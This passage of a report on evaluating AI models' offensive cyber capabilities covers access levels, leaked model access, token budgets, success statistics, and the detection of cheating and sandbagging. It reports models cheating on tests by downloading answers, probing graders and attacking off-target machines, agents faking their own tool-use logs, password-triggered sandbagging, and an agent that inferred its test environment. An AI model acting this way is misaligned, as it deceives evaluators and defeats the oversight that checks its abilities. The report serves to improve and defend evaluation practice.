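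AL3 helps the evaluator check whether the model failed deliberately. The evaluator can search the activations for signs that the model recognised a solution and avoided it, and can alter the internals to see whether performance jumps. The evaluator can also inspect the developer's scaffolding, full reports and transcripts to check whether the model ever got further in the developer's own tests. If these checks find nothing, the evaluator can say that the model probably lacked this ability at the time of testing. Some uncertainty remains because the methods may miss things and the developer may have left something out. A later checkpoint or a new tool could also make the finding obsolete.

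Anthropic's own check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on Mythos 5.1's cyber tests was at the black-box end of this range. Anthropic sampled 300 transcripts, and an AI grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. This is decent evidence against open sandbagging but weaker evidence against sandbagging that the model hides.

### The security case against wide access

An attacker could steal access to an unreleased model from anyone who has it. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack. Notes on how testers got past a filter would help criminals, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another. Misuse of the strongest models could do serious harm. In its assessment of chemical and biological risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly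 help well-resourced attackers.

Governments also treat access as a security matter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, which required the company to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

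Testers and partners had already had security failures by then. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced, two weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) added that they reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who works for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They had avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

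Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread further. It was not clear which vendor was involved (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

METR's failures are better documented because it published its own account. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model through METR's account. They used it for three weeks and spent credits worth about $600,000. Nobody noticed at first, partly because METR's evaluations normally use models heavily, and partly because the developer had supplied the credits free, so there was no bill. The key gave access only to public models. It had been on the personal server of a researcher who had no access to anything sensitive.

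In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that should have held only data from public models but also contained some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. METR found no sign that the hackers had reached the data.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries have found ways to give auditors access to confidential information. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the evaluator study its internals through a controlled connection. It can issue accounts that expire, give each person only the access the job requires, log every action and restrict the most sensitive work to its own offices. A dedicated liaison can reduce the burden on the company's staff. Tools that would let an evaluator examine a model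 without seeing its secrets are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

These measures would have helped METR, which has since added spending alerts where it could and made its credentials expire sooner. They may not have prevented the April case, if the reports are right that a contractor's worker provided the access, because a legitimate account holder can still share an account before it expires. Better monitoring might have caught the group sooner.

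Neither case involved grey-box or white-box access, as far as anyone has reported. Both began with stolen or misused credentials for ordinary use of a model, which suggests that the number of people with access matters at least as much as the depth of access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made a similar point to Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use Mythos, and said that each addition made a leak more likely. A small team of evaluators adds little to that number, though a leak of what the team holds could do more damage.

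The access levels rank how much an evaluator can learn, not how much harm a leak could do. METR counts hidden chains of thought and models without safeguards among its sensitive material, and both belong to AL1. A criminal would get more immediate use from a model without safeguards than from a developer's internal test reports, which an evaluator receives in full only at AL3. Many of the additions at AL2 and AL3 mainly put the developer's trade secrets at risk, although retraining and details of the filters could also help attackers. Security is therefore a strong reason to vet evaluators and guard their credentials, even at AL1, but a much weaker reason to withhold test reports or limit testing to a week when the developer already trusts the evaluator with a model without safeguards.

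## Choosing the tasks, the compute and the number of attempts

After obtaining a suitable version of the model, an evaluator chooses the tasks, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts. Each of these settings affects the score, and changing the token budget alone can shift it as much as a year of model progress. Readers can therefore learn little from a published success rate without knowing the settings used.

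### Difficulty and type of task

Evaluators cannot use a task to rank models if none of them can solve it. AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and before April 2025 every model failed every expert task. In AISI's tests a year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

Tasks can also become too easy. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 80% reliability. Only six of the tasks behind these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and that GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. These results set a minimum for both models but don't show how much longer a task either could complete.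 The task lengths are also rough, because AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

Cyber ranges stay informative for longer because evaluators can count the steps a model completes even when it doesn't finish the attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models on AISI's first two ranges, the 32-step "The Last Ones" and a seven-step attack on industrial control systems. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

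Step counts can mislead, because some steps take much longer than others. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but this represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would have needed. (AISI now puts the whole attack at 20 hours.)

Mythos Preview's average in April equalled that best run. It finished the range in three of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 did soon afterwards, and the newer checkpoint finished it in six.

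The type of task can change how models compare. AISI found a larger gap between open and closed models on its ranges than on its CTF tasks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on AISI's range "The Last Ones" than any other model in that comparison, including Claude Mythos 5. Yet Sol failed every attempt at the next range AISI published, which had stronger defences. AISI's summer 2026 study *More compute, more capability* reports that, even within a single set of tasks, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

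### Tools and feedback

Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one benchmark from 5% to 71%. AISI warns that evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate alone how many more tasks a model would solve with better tools or prompts, and that software bugs can stop an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise solve. AISI reads transcripts partly to catch these cases. Internet access can also raise a score, but it creates a risk to real systems.

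A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for hours fills it. AISI's scaffolding therefore uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. Without something like this, an evaluator could allow 50 million tokens and still measure only what the model can do before it loses track of its work.

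Telling a model whether its answers are right can also affect its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit several answers in the same run, with or without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, resubmission added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on three of the other four benchmarks in this comparison.

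The comparison did not cover cyber tasks, where AISI's models were always told whether they had finished. This is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker looking for a particular file generally knows when they have it. It would be less reasonable in a test where success is hard to recognise, so a report should state whether models were told.

### The token budget

AISI's March 2026 study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that recent models could use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets above 10 million. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

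Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the fifth takes 32 million, so the last few points require by far the most tokens.

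Folkerts, Payne and colleagues measured gains of up to 59% on the range "The Last Ones" when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The person running the model needed no special skill to get these gains. In AISI's summer study, no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs for cyber and software tasks rises with the time a human would take. AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. The limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these matter most in a test for dangerous ability.

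The token limit also affects estimates of progress. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 to 14 hours. That sevenfold increase equals about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

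AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its trend line because, without a limit, the best models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A constant limit also allows comparison with older models. The resulting figure is suitable for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because an attacker would not keep to the limit.

An evaluator can tell whether a token budget was large enough by plotting success against tokens used and checking whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues did this for ten models on 71 CTF tasks, and every curve was still rising at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could get no further.

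The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also levelled off, at an average that was high but short of the full 32 steps. In its May post, AISI had expected results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. The later analysis suggests that a moderately larger token budget would have added little for this checkpoint with this scaffolding. The checkpoint's remaining failures probably had a cause other than the budget, though the analysis used only five runs per model.

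Cost is a weak reason to keep the token budget for each attempt small. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten runs at $60 each produce three successes, each success costs $200. As the token budget grows, this figure tends to fall at first because more runs succeed, then rise because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

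METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, suggests that the raw score is enough if extra spending barely changes it and the budget was reasonable. If the score keeps rising with spending, the metric has to take spending into account. Scores on most cyber tasks keep rising in this way.

Many published results omit the information readers need to make this judgement. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether 61 sources, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, reported the limits used to obtain their scores on the study's benchmarks. Forty-two gave no token budget, and 34 omitted the number of independent attempts at each task.

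### How many attempts

A model that solves a range in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The 30% figure matters more if defenders would shut the attacker out after one failure, and the 97% figure matters more if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend their tokens on a few long runs or many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the ten short runs solved 72% of tasks and the long run solved 66%, but the short runs did better only when the total was at least 5 million tokens. The newest models generally gained less from splitting the budget. Splitting can also make a task impossible to finish. No model has completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten runs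 of 10 million would each end well short of what is needed.

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. It contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result, and for a 95% interval its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For six successes in ten, this gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. For three in ten, it gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

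A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few attempts. If every attempt succeeds, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though a few runs can't establish the success rate with certainty.

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on "The Last Ones" overlap widely, but overlap does not prove that the two success rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as three successes against six in about 37% of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). The May result on this range is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts partial progress in failed runs.

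The Wilson interval assumes that the attempts are independent, which evaluators have to take care to ensure. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. An evaluator that fails to reset the machines between attempts could count one break-in several times. Stopping as soon as the model succeeds also inflates the success rate, so an evaluator should set the stopping rule in advance. AISI has released a tool that continues with attempts where the uncertainty is large and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

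Published averages can also rest on different numbers of runs at different token budgets. AISI's April chart for "The Last Ones" includes 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The average is therefore less certain above 10 million tokens, where the budget matters most.

More attempts do not make up for having few tasks. A hundred runs on the range "The Last Ones" would give a precise success rate for that range but almost no information about a different network. AISI estimates the uncertainty in its time horizons by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs. With a single range, there is no second task to resample, so the interval covers only chance variation between attempts.

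### When every attempt fails

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is still 26%. At that rate, ten failures in a row would occur only 5% of the time. More generally, if the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exact upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For larger numbers of attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3. Dividing 3 by a success rate also gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is about 150 for a rate of 2%.

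| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The approximation always gives a higher figure than the exact bound. The difference hardly matters at 30 attempts but is large at five, and below three attempts the approximation exceeds 100%. Five attempts per task is common in AISI's tests, so the exact bound is the better choice there. For ten failures, some software reports an upper bound of 31% instead of 26%, because it calculates a two-sided interval and allows only a 2.5% error probability at the upper end.

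AISI's April post does not give the number of Mythos Preview's failed attempts on "Cooling Tower". If there were ten, a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all of them about one time in nine. The newer checkpoint's success in May could then reflect a modest improvement and some luck.

The bound also applies only to the settings of the test. If the budget is too small to finish the task, a thousand failures will give a correct bound of 0.3% for that budget, but this figure will be useless for any larger budget.

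### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

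*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from AISI's technical report. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for signs of attack). AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave them no further guidance.

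GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model used as a control, never succeeded.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
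| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Excluding GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is fair if the fault was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure would lower the interval to 65–99%, which would not change the conclusion.

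Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra either. Even if Sol had made only three of the 15 attempts, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455 if the two models were equally able. Sol's failures also show that the range was not so easy that any strong model would succeed. They do not show that Sol is incapable of such an attack, because with 12 failed attempts the exact upper bound on its success rate would be 22%.

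GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Since its median was above 73 million tokens, a limit of 50 million, which AISI uses for its hardest CTF tasks, would have turned at least six of the 12 successes into failures.

AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

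A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had intended, because the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Expert review of a design does not guarantee that the finished network matches it. The models still had to defeat the hardened internal systems, but these runs do not show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

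### What a solved range shows about defended organisations

Zero Energy answers part of the question that "The Last Ones" left open. In April, AISI could say only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks. It can now say that two models have broken into a network with many recommended protections, without human help or a deliberately planted weakness. AISI's simple scaffolding does not weaken this conclusion, because a success sets a lower bound on the models' capabilities. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results further.

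The finding does not extend to an organisation whose staff respond to attacks. Zero Energy had a hardened network with automatic endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a security team on duty throughout would have had most of a day to notice the attack. RAND argues that evaluations of offensive cyber ability must include active defenders, and in April AISI was planning ranges with real-time incident response.

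Several other differences made the range easier than a well-run real network. AISI turned off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow. An attacker with administrative control may still have to find valuable data, remove it and stay hidden, none of which the test measured.

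Other differences could make real organisations easier to attack. Zero Energy had no real users who might make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for identity and security. These services might stop an attacker or provide another way in. The 76% at the bottom of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval is not a success rate for real companies, and nobody can work one out by adding up these differences.

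Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile systems, so its skill is not limited to networks that an evaluator has built. But exploiting a flaw in one product is only part of an attack on an organisation, which may have other protections around the product and people monitoring it for attacks.

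The safeguards also affect who could carry out such an attack. AISI disabled them for these tests and states that the results do not reflect public use. Someone with an ordinary account would have to get past OpenAI's filters to use the capabilities tested on Zero Energy, but someone who had stolen the weights would not.

A more informative next test would keep the network the same and change only the defence. AISI could run 12 attempts with a response team on duty and 12 without, using the same model and budget. If the model still succeeded every time against the team, that would be much stronger evidence about defended organisations than a result from another undefended range. If its success rate fell sharply, the transcripts and alert logs would show which defences had stopped it and how long they took.

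## Checking whether a score counts

The program that scores a CTF task checks only the flag. In the Larkmoor Ferries exercise, an agent would get full marks for copying "grey heron 41" from a settings file the evaluator forgot to delete. An agent that had done everything right would get zero if a broken tool stopped it one command short of the flag. Larger budgets and more attempts don't correct either error, so somebody has to check how each result came about.

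### Answers the model did not work out

CAISI distinguishes two ways agents get credit they have not earned. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. CAISI found both when it searched its old transcripts in 2025. On Cybench, it identified three cases of GPT-5 solving a challenge with answers posted online, and one case of o3 doing so. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a specified software flaw, several models caused the required effect on the target without exploiting that flaw, and the scorer accepted it.

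It is not always obvious which shortcuts to ban, because real attackers take shortcuts too, and a rule that is too strict makes the score too low. An attacker can read a program's documentation or download its source code, but cannot look up a walkthrough of a break-in that nobody has done yet. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any additional information about the flaw. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI relaxed the rule to let models download the source code, because human researchers would do the same.

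AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often models try to cheat. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit. The label does not imply an intent to deceive. An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified.

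Every model in the study attempted to cheat in some of its runs, although no prompt had told it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed cases. The order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. The 95% Wilson interval for 67 of 475 runs is about 11% to 18%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many runs share a task. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more. Common ways of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the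 target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

The study does not give scores with and without the cheating. AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, the results include no successful cheating. The rates above also count attempts, many of which may not have helped the model. In CAISI's logs, for example, every model it checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but no guess was correct.

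### How far cheating moves a score

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, reports scores with and without passes that involved cheating. The researchers ran 22 models once on each of 23 Cybench challenges, with web search among the models' tools. When there was no rule against looking up answers, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, or 26.1% excluding the passes that involved cheating.

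The researchers then repeated the test with a short instruction to solve each challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. One model's second run was invalid, so the bottom row of the table covers the other 21 models.

| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
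| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 21 models together | 205 | 130 | 174 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same on raw passes, but GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high on clean passes. Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 once the models had a rule to follow, so it had evidently been able to solve many of the tasks whose answers it looked up. A cheated pass therefore doesn't show whether a model can do a task. Excluding cheated passes gives a sound lower bound on a model's ability, but on this evidence the bound for Opus 4.8 was less than half of what it could do.

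Some of the behaviour the study counts as cheating was ordinary research by models that had no instructions against searching. This matters for judging the models' conduct but not for the score, because a downloaded answer is not evidence of hacking skill, whether or not searching was forbidden.

METR ran into the same problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, using a success rate of 50% instead of AISI's 80%. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheated attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

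CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and scoring them as failures when they are common. When a release decision depends on the result, it is better to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Instructions alone do not close it. Kouremetis and colleagues found that models tried to cheat on 33% of tasks with no rule against it, 18.6% with the milder prompt, and 8.5% with a sterner prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Even with the sterner prompt, eight models passed at least one task by cheating, and the attempts shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites.

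### Tasks that may have no solution

A benchmark can also contain impossible tasks. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, for 198 of these tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July 2026. OpenAI says only that some of the benchmark's tasks may have no known solution, so anywhere from zero to 198 could be impossible.

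OpenAI's evidence therefore shows that at most 700 of the 898 tasks are solvable. If the other 198 are all impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and every published percentage should be multiplied by about 1.28 (898/700). The table applies this correction to two hypothetical results and two published ones, which the Substack author kenhuangus lists as 120 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 157 for Mythos Preview.

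| Tasks solved | Share of all 898 | If 99 are impossible | If all 198 are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (GPT-5.5) | 13.4% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| 157 (Mythos Preview) | 17.5% | 19.6% | 22.4% |
| 630 | 70.2% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| 700 | 78.0% | 87.6% | 100% |

The ranking of models stays the same, and at the low end the correction is only a few points. It matters most near the top. A model with 630 solved tasks appears to have failed almost a third of the benchmark, when it may have failed only a tenth of what was possible. (The last column assumes that Mythos Preview, which is not an OpenAI model, solved none of the 198.)

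Dropping the 198 would be a mistake, because some may just be very hard, like the expert-level CTF tasks at AISI that every model once failed. The 700 may also overstate the number of properly solved tasks, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and not whether the model had used the intended flaw. The evaluator can find out whether a task is solvable by running a known solution on the exact version that the model will face. Where no known solution exists, the report can give both percentages.

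Impossible tasks also encourage cheating. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it could not be solved, and the model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the July intrusion into Hugging Face were among the 198 unsolved ones. The company is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

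### Failures that are not inability

Many failed attempts reveal little about an agent's skill. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reviews 6,390 attempts at 71 CTF tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30% of its attempts. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although AISI had told them to use one in every turn.

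Refusals and broken tools usually leave visible traces, but sandbagging may not. To test how well evaluators can detect it, AISI set two of its own teams against each other. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. It trained two to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three did not sandbag. It also gave models odd behaviours, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team.

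The investigating team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

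Training was still the most useful tool. When the team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct worked example from the test, its full performance returned every time. Some honest models also improved, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters for a capability evaluation, because the evaluator wants the highest score the model can reach and doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. The method is harder to apply to cyber ranges. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect demonstration is hard to write, and that outside testers often lack the access they need to train a model.

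The contest was harder than current practice in one respect, because the sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, but it might also resist the training. All the models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ten models (five of them in a practice round) are too few to estimate a detection rate.

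There is little sign so far that models sandbag in ordinary cyber tests. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search of AISI's past test runs, across many models and tasks, that found some half-hearted refusals but no evidence of sandbagging. However, the search was for overt signs, and the contest showed that a model can sandbag without them.

### When the model recognises the test

To underperform only in tests, a model would first have to detect that it was being tested. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026), researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was running and why. From technical details in its surroundings, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred a staff member's full name, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.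 It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

OpenClaw was following instructions, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn if it looks, but not how often agents look without being told to. Removing every clue may not help, since AISI points out that an unnaturally empty environment is itself a sign of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can tell a test from real use and whether they tend to do so.

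In a CTF the model usually has good reason to suspect a test, and the ferry company's evaluator says that the company is fictional. That knowledge could lower or raise the score, because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, a model that recognises a capability test may sandbag or may use the knowledge to cheat. The benchmark measures how easily models can distinguish particular tests from real use. It can show that a test is conspicuous, but to find the effect on the score, an evaluator has to run the same tasks in a more and a less test-like setting and compare the results.

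### Reading thousands of transcripts

Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. In AISI's study, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning also misses many violations. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no hint of the violation in 40% of cases. Evaluators therefore have to examine the actions, but there are far too many for people to read.

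Spot checks often miss rare behaviour. Kouremetis and colleagues put the rate of cheating in CAISI's Cybench logs at 0.3% of transcripts. At that rate, a person who reads 100 transcripts at random has a 74% chance of finding no cheating (0.997¹⁰⁰).

So evaluators have AI graders read everything and people check some of it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system. Three models each receive the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples. Each model rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases where the average is at least 5. Staff confirmed each successful case by hand. Supplying the intended solution made the graders much more reliable, because without it they often flagged unusual but legitimate solutions as cheating.

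*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI graders lose track of long transcripts, report things that are not there, and sometimes favour text by models similar to themselves. Some start doing the task instead of grading it. The paper recommends splitting long transcripts into parts and making the grader cite the passage it relies on. It also recommends that people label a sample of runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and that the sample include runs in which the grader found nothing.

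The Dreadnode study shows why that last step is needed. Its AI judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious phrases and commands. The program also picked out many innocent actions, since reading a flag is often the proper way to finish an attack. The judge then reconsidered the runs on which it and the program disagreed, and a person settled what remained. But when both called a run clean, the pipeline accepted the verdict automatically, so a kind of cheating that neither detected would have stayed in the "clean" scores.

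AISI's estimate of how much its monitor misses has a similar gap, because it is based on examples that people had found. The transcript may also be unreliable. METR (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had successfully faked records of their own tool use, so evaluators need a log that agents cannot alter.

### What the report has to state

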